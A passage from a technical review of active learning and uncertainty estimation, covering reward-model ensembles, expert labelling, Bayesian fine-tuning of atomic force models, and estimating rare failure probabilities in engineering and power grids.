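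Prior functions, the partial fix that Young cites, address the problem more directly. Dwaracherla and colleagues used a version that penalises each head for moving away from its own random starting weights. On single comparisons, the resulting ensemble predicted choices about as well as one reward model. It did much better when they scored its predictions for two comparisons jointly, which tests whether the predictions reflect how the answer to one comparison would change the prediction for the other. This is good evidence for the ensemble, but the test does not isolate the effect of the penalty. The amount of disagreement also depends on settings that they tuned by trial, which is consistent with the earlier formula for linear ensembles, where the starting weights set the scale.

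Random heads can't distinguish between answers that have the same shared features. If an answer with the true date and one with a false date produce identical features, every head gives them the same reward, whatever function it started with. Every head then predicts a 50% chance that a person will prefer either answer, so the mutual information is zero and no rule based on disagreement between the heads will select the comparison for human judgement.

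Pretraining each ensemble member separately could help, because different networks might lose different distinctions. Gleave and Irving proposed this, possibly with several smaller models in place of one large one, but did not test it. Melo and colleagues, Dwaracherla and colleagues, and Asghari and colleagues each built their ensembles on a single pretrained model. Pretraining several models would repeat the most expensive part of development, and models trained on the same web text could still share mistakes. The savings with frozen features suggest that ensemble members with a shared base still disagree enough to be useful, at least for some comparisons.

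Researchers continue to develop Bayesian methods alongside ensembles. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (September 2026) still described uncertainty estimation for large reward models as a key challenge. Their method updates a distribution over network parameters as each comparison arrives. It used labels more efficiently than other Bayesian methods, but this result comes from benchmarks for controlling simulated robots, not from language models.

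### Expert labels at Google

Google has reported a much larger reduction in labels for a simpler kind of judgement, whether an advertisement is unsafe. According to *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (2025), a summary of a post on Google's research blog, the baseline used about 100,000 labels from crowd workers. The new method used 250 to 450 labels from experts, collected over five or six rounds and concentrated near the decision boundary, where the models had difficulty telling the classes apart. A model with 3.25 billion parameters agreed with the experts 55–65% more when trained on the expert labels than when trained on the crowd workers' labels.

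These numbers mean 220 to 400 times fewer labels. The factor of 10,000 in the title is a separate claim about Google's production systems, where the company says quality stayed the same or improved. All the figures are Google's own. The gain in agreement is relative, so it could mean a rise from 0.20 to 0.32 or from 0.50 to 0.80 on the agreement scale.

The comparison changed both which examples received labels and who supplied them. With two classes, choosing examples near the boundary is close to choosing those with the highest entropy, which gave Gleave and Irving no benefit on comparisons where people often disagree. Using experts who apply one standard consistently may explain the difference, because their labels for borderline advertisements are less random. Careless labels can also be biased in a consistent direction. Gleave and Irving cite a project that collected 60,000 comparisons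 of summaries and produced a model that copied the opening sentences of each article. Its developers thought that labellers short of time had preferred copied sentences because their accuracy was easy to check.

Selection may still have contributed a good deal. Unsafe advertisements are rare, like malignant lesions and barred galaxies, so a few hundred chosen at random would include very few. Training a third model on 450 expert labels for randomly chosen advertisements would show how much the selection contributed and how much the experts did, and those labels would add little to the cost.

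## Simulating atoms: fine-tuning a pretrained model where reactions happen

In atomic simulation, a computer program supplies the labels, so they cost computing time instead of people's attention. The models that learn from them are interatomic force models, which predict how the atoms in a molecule or crystal push and pull on one another. The input is the element and position of every atom, and the output is the potential energy $E$ of that arrangement. The force on atom $i$ follows from how the energy changes as its position $r_i$ changes:

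$$F_i = -\frac{\partial E}{\partial r_i}.$$

At each step, a simulation program uses these forces to move every atom slightly according to Newton's laws, then computes the forces for the new positions. One step covers about a femtosecond ($10^{-15}$ seconds), so a picosecond takes about a thousand steps.

Accurate forces usually come from density functional theory (DFT), an approximate method for solving the quantum-mechanical equations of the electrons. Rensmeyer, Kramer and Niggemann (2025), in *On-the-Fly Fine-Tuning of Foundational Neural Network Potentials*, estimate that using DFT to simulate a 162-atom crystal for 30 picoseconds would take three months on their two processors. A trained force model needs a negligible fraction of that time, but it has to learn from DFT results first. Many users therefore start from a model pretrained on DFT results for a wide range of compounds and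 fine-tune it on a few DFT results for their own material.

Most of the pretraining data come from relaxations, in which a program shifts the atoms of a crystal until the forces on them vanish, so the model is trained mainly on arrangements near an energy minimum. A chemical reaction, or an atom's jump from one site in a crystal to another, passes through a transition state, the highest point on the easiest path between two minima. The height of that point above the starting minimum is the energy barrier $\Delta E$. The rate of jumps at temperature $T$ is roughly proportional to $e^{-\Delta E/k_BT}$, where $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature $k_BT$ is about 0.026 electronvolts (eV), so if a model underestimates a barrier by 0.3 eV, its atoms jump about 100,000 times too often.

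### Barriers that come out too low

Errors of this size are common. *Overcoming systematic softening in universal machine learning interatomic potentials by fine-tuning* (Deng, Choi and colleagues, 2024) tested three pretrained models, M3GNet, CHGNet and MACE-MP-0, on arrangements of atoms unlike those in their training data. For 470 paths that magnesium ions take through crystals, the average error in the energy barrier was 0.30 eV for MACE-MP-0, 0.39 eV for CHGNet and 0.49 eV for M3GNet. Most of the predicted barriers were too low.

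Deng and colleagues call this softening, because the models make the energy surface too flat away from its minima. To measure how common it is, they simulated 1,000 compounds at 1,000 kelvin, took ten high-energy arrangements of each, and fitted a line to each compound's predicted forces against its DFT forces. The slope would be 1 if the errors were purely random. For each of the three models, the slope was below 1 in more than 90% of the compounds.

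An ensemble of these three models would give little warning of the problem. If they underestimate a barrier by 0.30, 0.39 and 0.49 eV, their predictions have a standard deviation of about 0.1 eV, but their average is 0.39 eV too low. The reward models probably had the same kind of shared error, but here researchers have measured its direction.

A shared error with a known direction is easy to reduce. Deng and colleagues multiplied all of CHGNet's predictions for one lithium compound by a single number fitted to one high-energy structure. The slope rose from 0.859 to 0.965, and the average force error fell from 0.190 to 0.166 eV per ångström (an ångström is $10^{-10}$ metres). Fine-tuning all the parameters on ten structures reduced the error to 0.125. Across the 1,000 compounds, however, correcting the slope would remove only about 15% of the force error. The ten structures also came from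 a DFT simulation of the same compound, and a force model is supposed to replace such simulations.

The three models date from 2021 to 2023, and softening has since decreased. Deng and colleagues found less of it in larger models and cite a Google DeepMind model, trained on 89 million structures, that reduced softening but did not eliminate it.

### A prior centred on the pretrained weights

Rensmeyer and colleagues find the structures that need labels while the simulation runs. They use the pausing loop described earlier, which runs DFT whenever the model's uncertainty about the current step is too high. Most pretrained force models don't provide an uncertainty estimate, so the researchers turn the pretrained model into a Bayesian neural network to get one.

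Their prior assumes that the pretrained weights $\theta_0$ are nearly right for the new material. It is a bell curve around those weights with a small standard deviation $\sigma_{TL}$:

$$p(\theta) = \mathcal{N}(\theta_0,\ \sigma_{TL}^2 I).$$

After the labels $D$ have come in, the negative logarithm of the posterior is, up to a constant,

$$\frac{\lVert \theta-\theta_0\rVert^2}{2\sigma_{TL}^2} \;-\; \sum_{j}\log p(y_j \mid x_j,\theta).$$

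The first term penalises weights for moving away from their pretrained values, and the second penalises a poor fit to the DFT results. The simulation starts with one labelled structure and no validation set that could reveal overfitting, so the first term is there to keep the network from overfitting at this stage. The second term gains influence as labels accumulate.

The program then draws eight sets of weights from the posterior using a form of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. Each set has its own chain, which runs for 2,000 steps from its previous position after every new label. The prediction is the average of the eight predicted energies, and their spread gives the standard deviation $\sigma$. Rensmeyer and colleagues say four sets can be enough, but the estimates get noticeably worse with fewer.

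This prior pulls all eight networks towards the same pretrained weights, so any error in those weights is likely to persist in all eight until a label contradicts it. The penalty on Dwaracherla and colleagues' reward heads, by contrast, helped to keep the heads apart.

### Calibrating while the simulation runs

The user sets a tolerated energy error $K$. At each step, the program estimates the probability that the true error exceeds $K$. If that probability is above 5%, the program pauses for a DFT calculation. The estimate depends on the size of $\sigma$, but the usual way of rescaling $\sigma$ needs a set of known errors, which does not exist at the start.

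Rensmeyer and colleagues therefore estimate the scale during the run. They assume that errors have variance $\sigma^2/\lambda$, so that $\lambda = 1/4$ means errors twice as large as the disagreement. The unknown $\lambda$ gets a Gamma prior, a distribution over positive numbers with two settings, $a$ and $b$. After $n$ DFT checks with errors $e_j$ and disagreements $\sigma_j$, the next error follows a Student's t-distribution (a bell curve with heavier tails) with $2a+n$ degrees of freedom and scale

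$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2b+\sum_{j} e_j^2/\sigma_j^2}{2a+n}}.$$

After many checks, the square root approaches the ordinary scale factor $s$ from the first section. Early in the run, the prior acts like $2a$ invented checks whose squared ratios of error to disagreement add up to $2b$. The values chosen for MACE-MP-0, $a=1.5$ and $b=10$, amount to three invented checks with errors about 2.6 times the disagreement. Before any real check, the error has a 5% chance of exceeding 8.2 times the disagreement. After 30 real checks with errors typically twice the disagreement, the threshold for that 5% chance falls to 4.2 times the disagreement.

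The prior starts out cautious because early overconfidence can go uncorrected. Suppose errors are really about twice the disagreement, but in the first two checks they happen to be a tenth of it. Without the prior, the scale factor would be 0.1, and the program would pause only once the disagreement exceeded five times $K$, when a typical error would be ten times $K$. The program would rarely pause, and since it measures its errors only at pauses, it would get almost no evidence that the scale factor was wrong. With the prior, the same two checks leave the bound at 5.1 times the disagreement, so the program still pauses when the disagreement reaches about a fifth of $K$. If this is too cautious, the program runs unnecessary DFT calculations, but each one adds a check that helps correct the scale factor.

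The prior cannot help with an error that all eight networks share. If their energy predictions agree but are wrong, the program does not pause, and the error never enters the sum. The method also uses one $\lambda$ for the whole run. Rensmeyer and colleagues note that the right value may change when a material changes phase, and suggest giving more weight to recent checks.

### Ethanol, a phase change and moving protons

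They ran the full method on three materials, using two tolerances for one of them. Energies are in kilocalories per mole (kcal/mol), where 1 kcal/mol is about 0.043 eV. The last two columns describe the model's errors at the steps where it paused for DFT.

| Simulation | Tolerated error | DFT calculations | Errors above tolerance | Root mean square error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethanol molecule | 0.5 | 65 | 4.6% | 0.20 |
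| Lanthanum manganite crystal | 6 | under 100 | 4.5% | 2.7 |
| Protons in calcium zirconium sulfide | 15 | 31 | 3.2% | 6.8 |
| Protons in calcium zirconium sulfide | 5 | 285 | 2.5% | 2.1 |

At these steps, where the program paused, it had predicted a more than 5% chance that the error was too large, so it slightly overestimated that chance.

Ethanol has three stable shapes, one called anti and two mirror-image ones called gauche, and at 300 kelvin the molecule occasionally twists from one to another. In the first three picoseconds of the ten-picosecond run, transitions between the two gauche shapes took up about 5% of the time but received 10 of the 63 DFT calculations, or 16%. That is about three times their share of the time, but it comes from one short run, and several of the ten calculations may belong to the same twist. On 150 structures picked at random from the whole run, the fine-tuned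 model had an error of 0.142 kcal/mol, compared with 0.958 for the pretrained model.

Lanthanum manganite changes its crystal structure at about 750 kelvin. Below that temperature, the bonds between manganese and oxygen have three distinct lengths, and above it they are roughly equal. Rensmeyer and colleagues simulated the crystal at 300 kelvin, then at 800, then at 300 again. The pretrained MACE-MP-0 predicted the high-temperature structure throughout, which was wrong at 300 kelvin, while the fine-tuned model predicted the correct structure each time. DFT calculations stopped early in the first 300-kelvin stage and resumed after the jump to 800 kelvin, as they should. When the researchers recalculated 1,800 structures with DFT, errors were generally larger where the eight networks disagreed more, but some structures had large errors even though the networks nearly agreed.

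In calcium zirconium sulfide, protons jump between sulfur atoms that come close together. In simulations with the pretrained model, the protons moved much too freely, jumping across gaps where a jump should need a lot of energy. A softened energy surface would have this effect. Fine-tuning with the 15 kcal/mol tolerance made the protons much less mobile but left the gap at the moment of jumping slightly too wide. With the 5 kcal/mol tolerance, the gap closely matched an earlier DFT simulation. A barrier that is 0.3 eV too low is an error of about 7 kcal/mol, which only the looser tolerance allows. Fine-tuning took less than a day with the looser tolerance and about a week with the stricter one.

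The preference for rare states was weaker in this crystal. After the first 5,000 steps of the stricter run, DFT calculations were 56% more frequent in the 15 femtoseconds around a proton jump than in other windows of the same length. The rule uses the total energy of all 162 atoms, so uncertainty about one proton and its neighbours is easily lost in the total. Rensmeyer and colleagues plan to use the uncertainty of the force on each atom instead, which would allow a stricter tolerance for the protons.

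These results show that fine-tuning on the selected structures works, but it is unclear how much the selection contributed, because no run used the same number of DFT calculations at random or evenly spaced steps. Evenly spaced calculations might have achieved much of the improvement, since ten structures were enough to remove a third of CHGNet's error in the test by Deng and colleagues.

### When a rare state looks like a common one

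Rensmeyer and colleagues suspect that some of the confident errors arise because the prior keeps all eight networks close to the pretrained weights. Another possible cause is that a small movement of the atoms can abruptly change which states the electrons occupy, and the model has no information about electrons.

A linear model with two features shows how the first of these could hide a rare event. The prediction is $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, each weight has a prior variance of 1, and the noise variance is 1. The model has seen 99 common cases, all with the features (1, 0). They reduce the variance of $w_1$ to $1/(1+99) = 0.01$ and leave the variance of $w_2$ at 1, so the epistemic variance of a prediction is

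$$0.01\,x_1^2 + x_2^2.$$

| Input | Features | Variance | BALD score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common case | (1, 0) | 0.01 | 0.005 nats |
| Rare case with its own feature | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.347 nats |
| Rare case represented almost like a common one | (0.995, 0.1) | 0.02 | 0.010 nats |

If the program pauses when the variance exceeds 0.1, it pauses for the rare case in the second row but not for the one in the third. If the true value in the third row is 2 higher than the model predicts, the error is about 14 times the stated standard deviation of 0.14.

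Lowering the threshold does not solve the problem in practice. The standard deviation is 0.10 for the common case and 0.14 for the overlooked rare case, about 40% higher. By Tangsali and colleagues' formula, a standard deviation estimated from eight networks has a relative error of about 27%, so among thousands of common steps, many would look more uncertain than the rare one by chance. Labeling the overlooked case would also correct only about 2% of its error, compared with 50% for the rare case that has its own feature.

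A network pretrained near energy minima may well represent some transition states this way, because its training did little to teach it to distinguish a bond about to break from one that is only vibrating. Unlike the linear model, it can change its features during fine-tuning, so a label could help it much more. But the simulation has to pause first to get that label, and a tight prior makes the eight networks less likely to disagree about the features.

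### Learning from scratch with a Gaussian process

FLARE, an earlier method from *On-the-Fly Active Learning of Interpretable Bayesian Force Fields for Atomistic Rare Events* (Vandermause, Torrisi and colleagues, 2019), has no pretraining, so it avoids the problem of inherited features. It uses a Gaussian process whose kernel directly compares the distances within pairs and triples of atoms. If two atoms come closer together than in any training example, their similarity to the training data falls and the variance rises. In one test, the researchers trained the model only on atoms in perfect aluminium and then removed one atom from the crystal. The atoms nearest the gap tended to have the highest uncertainty.

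The rule for pausing is also local. The program runs DFT when the epistemic uncertainty of the force on any atom exceeds a chosen multiple of the noise that the Gaussian process has estimated from the data. It then adds only the most uncertain atoms and their surroundings to the training set. The threshold therefore adapts to the material, and the user doesn't set an error tolerance in physical units. When the researchers melted aluminium during a run, the forces in the liquid were more varied, which raised both the estimated noise and the threshold. The run needed fewer than 100 DFT calculations.

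Silver iodide, in which silver ions start to move freely at about 420 kelvin, needed 39 DFT calculations. Vandermause and colleagues used the trained model to simulate 10,976 atoms, and the silver ions began to move freely between 400 and 450 kelvin. For the gap left by a missing atom moving through aluminium, the training run covered a nanosecond, needed no DFT calculations after the first 400 picoseconds, and was over 300 times as fast as an equivalent DFT simulation.

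FLARE's uncertainty has an upper limit, like the variance in the first section's formula. Vandermause and colleagues trained a model on aluminium atoms displaced by up to 5% of the crystal spacing and tested it on larger displacements. Beyond 20%, the uncertainty hardly rose, although the errors kept growing. This does little harm when deciding whether to pause the simulation, since the uncertainty is already far above the threshold, but it matters more when estimating how wrong the forces are.

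The number of DFT calculations doesn't show whether pretraining helped, because the FLARE and Bayesian fine-tuning runs had different materials and accuracy targets. FLARE used between 16 and 237 calculations on the materials with full training details, and the Bayesian fine-tuning runs used between 31 and 285. Rensmeyer and colleagues argue that modern neural networks need less data than Gaussian processes. Their evidence that pretraining helps comes from separate tests on existing data sets, where a network with the pretrained prior was more accurate than one without it for the same number of labels. In a FLARE test of selection on an alloy of five elements, training on the most uncertain atoms gave lower errors than training on the same number of random ones.

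### Selecting by the pretrained model's own features

Pretraining does not have to blur rare states. In *Pretrained Model Representations as Acquisition Signals for Active Learning of MLIPs*, Varga-Umbrich, Surana and colleagues (2026) used the features of a pretrained model to choose reaction data ("MLIP" stands for machine learning interatomic potential, another name for a force model). They measured similarity in two ways. One compares the network's internal activations for two structures. The other compares the gradients

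$$\phi(x) = \nabla_\theta E_\theta(x),$$

which describe how the predicted energy of a structure would change if someone adjusted the weights. If two structures have nearly parallel gradients, training on one changes the prediction for the other in nearly the same way. In the linear example, the gradient is simply the pair of features, so the overlooked rare case has a similarity of 0.995 with the common ones.

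Either kind of similarity can serve as the kernel of a Gaussian process, whose variance ranks the candidates without an ensemble. Varga-Umbrich and colleagues computed the similarities between structures from five reactions, ordered from starting material through transition state to product. With the pretrained gradients, the reactions stayed separate and the stages within each one remained distinguishable. With gradients from an untrained network, the structures looked more alike, so pretraining had sharpened the distinctions that matter for finding transition states.

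The pretrained network's activations also gave better calibrated uncertainties. The researchers left the pretrained predictions unchanged and used a Gaussian process to model the remaining errors. Its 90% intervals contained 88% of the true values with the pretrained activations, compared with 64% with activations from an untrained network and 74% with a standard hand-designed description of atomic surroundings.

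In the largest tests, the model started with 50 labelled structures and received 150 more in each of 20 rounds. The table shows how many fewer rounds the model needed to reach the same error when structures were selected by gradients rather than at random. The selection rule also favoured large groups of structures that the training set did not yet cover.

| Data set | Energy, root mean square | Force, root mean square | Energy, mean absolute | Force, mean absolute |
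|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMechDB | 20% | 25% | 5% | 0% |
| RGD | 11% | 10% | 15% | 0% |
| Transition1x, 100 reactions | 83% | 50% | 62% | 25% |
| Average | 38% | 28% | 27% | 8% |

The averages depend heavily on Transition1x, and each result comes from two runs. The gains are larger for the root mean square error, which gives large errors more weight, so selection mainly reduced the largest errors. Those errors may matter to someone simulating reactions, but the typical force error on the other two data sets did not improve.

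Ensembles did less well. Varga-Umbrich and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of the pretrained model that differed only in the order of their training data. Selecting training data by how much the copies disagreed about energy took 13% more rounds than random selection to reach the same mean absolute energy error. They point out that it is hard to make copies of one pretrained model diverse, as Gleave and Irving also suspected. That difficulty probably doesn't fully explain the result, because ensembles trained from scratch with different starting weights gave similar results.

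The method needs a pool that already contains transition states, whereas the pausing loop has to reach them during the simulation. Its memory use grows with the square of the pool's size, and the researchers expect a single graphics processor to run out of memory at about 100,000 candidates. They tested only one pretrained model and did not compare their method with Bayesian fine-tuning.

### Large savings and biased training sets

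*Active Learning for Interatomic Potentials* (Chepkasov, Shapeev and Kvashnin, 2026) reviews more than seventy studies and concludes that active learning often cuts the number of DFT calculations needed for a model of one material by a factor of ten. One of the clearest comparisons with a simpler method comes from a simulation of lithium at its melting point. Running DFT only on structures outside the range of the training data took about 50 additional calculations, and the simulation never broke down. Adding a structure every 100 steps took 1,500 calculations, and the simulation still broke down. Shapeev, who co-wrote the review, helped develop the successful method.

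Savings this large are usually reported for models trained from scratch, and they may be smaller with a pretrained model. The review describes a test on silicon by Liu and colleagues. Models trained from scratch on a small subset of the data had an energy error of 10.6 millielectronvolts (meV) per atom when the subset was chosen at random and 8.3 when it was chosen by uncertainty. Fine-tuning a pretrained model reduced the error to 3.9, a larger improvement than selection had given.

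Fine-tuning can also make a model less accurate on the kind of data it was pretrained on. When Hwang and colleagues fine-tuned MACE-MP-0 on gold surfaces, its error on that kind of data rose from 11 to 302 meV per atom. Including some of the pretraining data in the fine-tuning limited the error to 27 meV per atom, but took about 100 times as long.

Actively chosen structures are not a representative sample of those the model will be used on. Chepkasov and colleagues warn that testing a model on such data can make it look more reliable than it is. Selecting by uncertainty alone can also fill the training set with distorted arrangements that would never occur in reality, and in at least one study this made active learning worse than random selection. Rensmeyer and colleagues avoided part of the testing problem by checking random steps of their simulations. But their own model had produced those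 simulations, so the checks could not cover any state that the model should have reached but didn't.

Which model runs the simulation can therefore matter as much as the choice of labels. Hänseroth and colleagues, whose work the review also covers, studied how the gap left by a missing sulfur atom moves through molybdenum disulfide. Fine-tuning on 2,000 structures from a simulation run by MACE-MP-0 did not give the right energy barrier, even though that model's softened energy surface makes high-energy states easier to reach. Fine-tuning in three rounds, with the model from each round running the simulation for the next, gave the right barrier with only 600 structures in total. The pausing loop has the same advantage, since each update changes the simulation that follows.

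According to the review, uncertainty estimates are often least reliable where they matter most, and ordinary accuracy tests may not reveal this. Kang and colleagues trained force models for 112 materials and reached errors below 1 meV per atom, but in about 9% of the materials the models still got rare events qualitatively wrong. For copper iodide, the model failed to predict a defect that forms spontaneously, and for silver gallium selenide, it predicted a stable state that does not exist. They corrected both errors with 300 to 330 further DFT calculations, using a rule that favoured uncertain structures but penalised those with implausibly high energies. Such a rule can only select states that the simulation reaches. In 0.5 nanoseconds of ordinary simulation at 350 kelvin, a proton in the molecule acetylacetone never moved between its two oxygen atoms. When Kulichenko and colleagues added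 a force that pushed the simulation towards uncertain structures, the proton moved between them 90 times.

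## Estimating the chance of extreme events from few simulations

Pushing a simulation towards rare states, as Kulichenko and colleagues did with the proton, produces examples of those states but doesn't by itself show how often they would occur naturally. Engineers often need that frequency, for example to decide whether a design is safe enough. The direct way to get it is plain Monte Carlo sampling. One draws random conditions (wind, waves, loads) from their known distribution, simulates each of them, and takes the fraction that fail as the estimate. If the true failure probability is $p$, the relative standard error after $N$ runs is

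$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{Np}}.$$

For a failure probability of 1 in 100,000, reducing the relative standard error to 10% takes about 10 million runs, of which about 100 fail. At 2.5 seconds per run, which is quick for an engineering simulation, that is 290 days of computing. Almost all of that time is spent simulating ordinary conditions and confirming that they are safe.

### Running the cases that might be on the wrong side

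A failure probability depends only on which side of a threshold each output falls. So a surrogate model can be badly wrong about a safe case's output without affecting the estimate, as long as it still predicts that the case is safe. *AK-MCS* (Echard, Gayton and Lemaire, 2011) introduced a method based on this fact. The name stands for active learning, kriging (engineers' term for Gaussian process prediction) and Monte Carlo simulation.

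The engineer draws a large pool of random conditions, as in plain sampling, but simulates only a few dozen of them. A Gaussian process fitted to those runs gives every other candidate a mean $\mu(x)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(x)$. With $T$ for the failure threshold, each candidate then gets the score

$$U(x) = \frac{|\mu(x) - T|}{\sigma(x)}.$$

The engineer simulates the candidate with the lowest score, refits the Gaussian process and repeats. Under the standard stopping rule, the loop ends when every candidate has a score of at least 2. The estimated failure probability is then the fraction of the pool that the Gaussian process predicts will fail.

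The score is the distance to the threshold in standard deviations. If the Gaussian process is right about its own errors, the chance that a candidate is really on the other side is the area of a bell curve beyond $U$ standard deviations. Suppose outputs above 10 count as failures:

| Candidate | Mean | Standard deviation | $U$ | Chance that it fails after all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 1 | 2.0 | 2.3% |
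| B | 4 | 4 | 1.5 | 6.7% |
| C | −15 | 5 | 5.0 | 0.00003% |

AK-MCS runs B first, although A's prediction is much closer to the threshold. The highest-entropy rule would run C first because its output is the hardest to predict, but the result would almost certainly not change the failure count.

In several examples, Echard and colleagues' method needed fewer simulations than other surrogate methods and estimated the failure probability more accurately. Estimating a probability of 1 in 100,000 to within 10% still requires a pool of 10 million random conditions, as many as plain sampling. The method saves time by evaluating nearly all of them with the surrogate, which is far faster than the simulation.

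The stopping rule also relies on accurate standard deviations. If they are three times too small, a reported score of 2 should be 0.67, and the chance of error is 25% instead of 2.3%. In *AK-MCS-C2*, Jaber, Chabridon and Mougeot address this with conformal prediction, which sets the width of each interval from the surrogate's errors on cases left out of its training. The resulting guarantees on the prediction errors don't depend on the bell-curve assumption.

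### Short circuits in a power grid

*Probabilistic Assessment of Rare Transient Instability Events via Kriging-based Active Learning Framework* (Liu, Wang and Wang, May 2026) applies the $U$ score to power grids. When a short circuit hits a line, protective equipment disconnects the line after a fraction of a second. If this takes too long, the generators fall out of step with one another and the grid becomes unstable. The maximum duration of a short circuit that the grid can survive depends on electricity demand and the available wind and solar power. Liu and colleagues define the stability margin as this maximum duration minus the actual duration, so a negative margin means instability.

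They used a 59-node test grid, where 17 loads and 6 wind farms vary at random, and a 240-node grid with 16 wind farms and 19 solar farms. For the second grid, they drew the wind and solar output from a year of historical data. For each fault, they started with 50 simulations and a pool of 100,000 conditions. In each round, they simulated the 10 conditions with the lowest $U$ and refitted the Gaussian process. They stopped when the last five estimates of the failure probability were within 2% of each other, or after 40 rounds.

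To check the results, they also simulated all 100,000 conditions for each fault. The table covers the seven faults with the lowest probabilities of instability. The last column is for a Gaussian process trained on 500 simulations without active selection.

| Grid and fault | True probability | Simulations | Unstable cases found | False alarms among cases flagged | Found without selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
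| 59 nodes, fault 1 | 0.41% | 440 | 79.3% | 8.4% | 10.2% |
| 59 nodes, fault 2 | 0.57% | 330 | 74.0% | 15.1% | 14.6% |
| 59 nodes, fault 3 | 1.23% | 260 | 90.3% | 6.2% | 53.5% |
| 240 nodes, fault 1 | 0.08% | 190 | 100.0% | 0.0% | 11.0% |
| 240 nodes, fault 2 | 0.29% | 380 | 91.6% | 0.0% | 41.6% |
| 240 nodes, fault 3 | 0.70% | 280 | 98.3% | 0.7% | 71.0% |
| 240 nodes, fault 4 | 0.97% | 310 | 90.3% | 3.7% | 0.0% |

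Both columns use the same kind of model, so the difference between them is good evidence that the selection rule helps. With selection, the model found more of the unstable cases for every fault in the table, using fewer simulations. A neural network trained on 5,000 unselected simulations also did worse than the model with selection, finding only 58.6% of the unstable cases for fault 1 on the smaller grid. Selection helps much less when failures are common. For a fault that made the smaller grid unstable 29% of the time, the Gaussian process found 95.7% of the unstable cases with selection and 94.5% without it.

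Estimating the chance of the rarest fault on the 240-node grid took about half an hour with active selection, whereas 100,000 simulations at 9 seconds each take about ten days.

The stopping rule was less reliable. It checks only whether the estimate has stopped changing, and an estimate can settle on a wrong value. For fault 2 on the smaller grid, the loop stopped after 330 simulations with a quarter of the unstable cases still undetected. The detection figures imply an estimated probability of about 0.50%, which is 13% too low, although the last five estimates had agreed to within 2%. When Liu and colleagues turned the stopping rule off, faults 1 and 2 took about 70 rounds, or 740 simulations, to reach 90% detection with under 5% false alarms. They suspect that the boundary between stable and unstable conditions has a more complicated shape for these two faults, but they cannot measure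 this beforehand.

A surrogate can estimate the probability of failure correctly and still misidentify which cases fail, because missed failures and false alarms can cancel out. For fault 3 on the larger grid, the model without selection missed 29% of the unstable cases, and 29% of the cases it flagged were stable. It therefore flagged about as many cases as were actually unstable, and its probability estimate was almost exactly right. But it would have misled an engineer who used it to learn which weather conditions endanger the grid.

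A test with a smaller pool confirmed that the pool has to contain enough failures. For fault 3 on the 59-node grid, a pool of 1,000 conditions holds only about 12 unstable ones. With that pool, the method found 67.2% of the unstable cases, compared with 90.3% with the larger pool, and estimated a probability of 0.92% instead of 1.18%. For a fault with a 14.5% probability of instability, the smaller pool worked as well as the larger one.

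### Giving rare outputs more weight

The $U$ score requires a fixed threshold, but the designer of an offshore platform may not have one yet, and may want the probability of every high load before deciding how strong to make the structure. In *A sequential sampling strategy for extreme event statistics in nonlinear dynamical systems*, Mohamad and Sapsis (2018) choose each new simulation by how much it should improve the estimate of the output's whole probability distribution. They compare distributions by the logarithms of their densities, so errors about rare outputs are not negligible. Mistaking a density of 0.001 for 0.002 counts as much as mistaking 0.1 for 0.2.

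Mohamad and Sapsis tested the method on an offshore platform in irregular waves. The simulation has millions of variables, but 10 to 20 selected runs were enough to estimate the extreme-event statistics accurately. They say the method is practical when a moderate number of parameters describe the conditions. The number of variables inside the simulation matters much less, because the surrogate does not have to model them individually.

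Later work often uses a simpler score, which multiplies the surrogate's variance by a weight:

$$a(x) = \frac{p(x)}{p_{\mu}(\mu(x))}\,\sigma^2(x).$$

Here $p(x)$ is the probability density of the conditions $x$, and $p_\mu(\mu(x))$ is the density of the predicted output across all conditions. The weight is high when the conditions are fairly likely but the predicted output is rare. Three sea states illustrate the effect:

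| Sea state | Density of conditions | Density of predicted load | Variance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common sea, common load | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Rare sea, common load | 0.01 | 0.4 | 4 | 0.1 |
| Rare sea, rare load | 0.01 | 0.001 | 1 | 10 |

Ranking by variance alone would pick the rare sea state that produces a common load. The weighted score ranks it last, because unusual conditions with ordinary consequences contribute little to the tail of the distribution. Huang and colleagues' weighted loss had a similar purpose, but the user chose its weights, whereas here the rarity of the predicted output determines them.

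*Discovering and forecasting extreme events via active learning in neural operators* (Pickering, Guth and colleagues, 2022) combines ensembles of neural operators with a method for choosing training data that targets extreme events. Neural operators are networks that take a whole function as input, such as the shape of the sea surface, instead of a short list of numbers. The paper covers pandemic spikes, rogue waves and structural failures, and the ensembles clearly outperformed Gaussian processes.

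Ensembles of just two members did best. This is surprising because, by Tangsali and colleagues' formula, a standard deviation estimated from two members has a relative error of about 71%. Two members may be enough because a rough variance is adequate when the weights differ by a factor of up to 400, as in the example above.

### Starting without an extreme event

Sapsis, who co-wrote both of these papers, later objected to the approach. In *Extreme Event Aware (η-) Learning*, Chang and Sapsis (2025) argued that active learning for extremes assumes that the first samples already include a few extreme events. If they don't, the learner explores more or less at random until it hits one. This could happen with the weighted score because, if the surrogate predicts ordinary loads everywhere, the score gives no special weight to the conditions that would cause an extreme load.

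The first samples often contain no extreme event. If extreme conditions have a probability of 1 in 1,000, 51 random runs have a 95% chance of missing them, and a random search takes 1,000 runs on average to find them.

Two other papers reach the opposite conclusion. Pickering and colleagues write that their method uncovers extremes regardless of the state of the initial data. Liu and colleagues say that the $U$ score still works when the first 50 simulations are all stable, as they often were for the rarest faults. They attribute this to their surrogate learning from the size of the stability margin rather than from the labels "stable" and "unstable". A classifier trained only on stable cases has no basis for calling any candidate unstable, so its entropy is close to zero everywhere. A model of the margin trained on the same runs can still learn that the margin shrinks as the wind drops.

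The comparison with an earlier method is consistent with this explanation. On the smaller grid, a random forest (an ensemble of decision trees) that selected by entropy found 42.8% and 35.5% of the unstable cases for the two rarest faults, compared with 79.3% and 74.0% for the $U$ score. But the two methods also use different types of model, so this doesn't prove that selecting by entropy caused the lower percentages.

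Both positions can be right, because they apply to different problems. Take a surrogate that has seen only stable runs, with failure at a margin of zero:

| Shape of the problem | Predicted margin at the undiscovered failure | Standard deviation | $U$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin falls steadily as wind drops | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Margin is flat except for a narrow pit | 5 | 0.5 | 10 |

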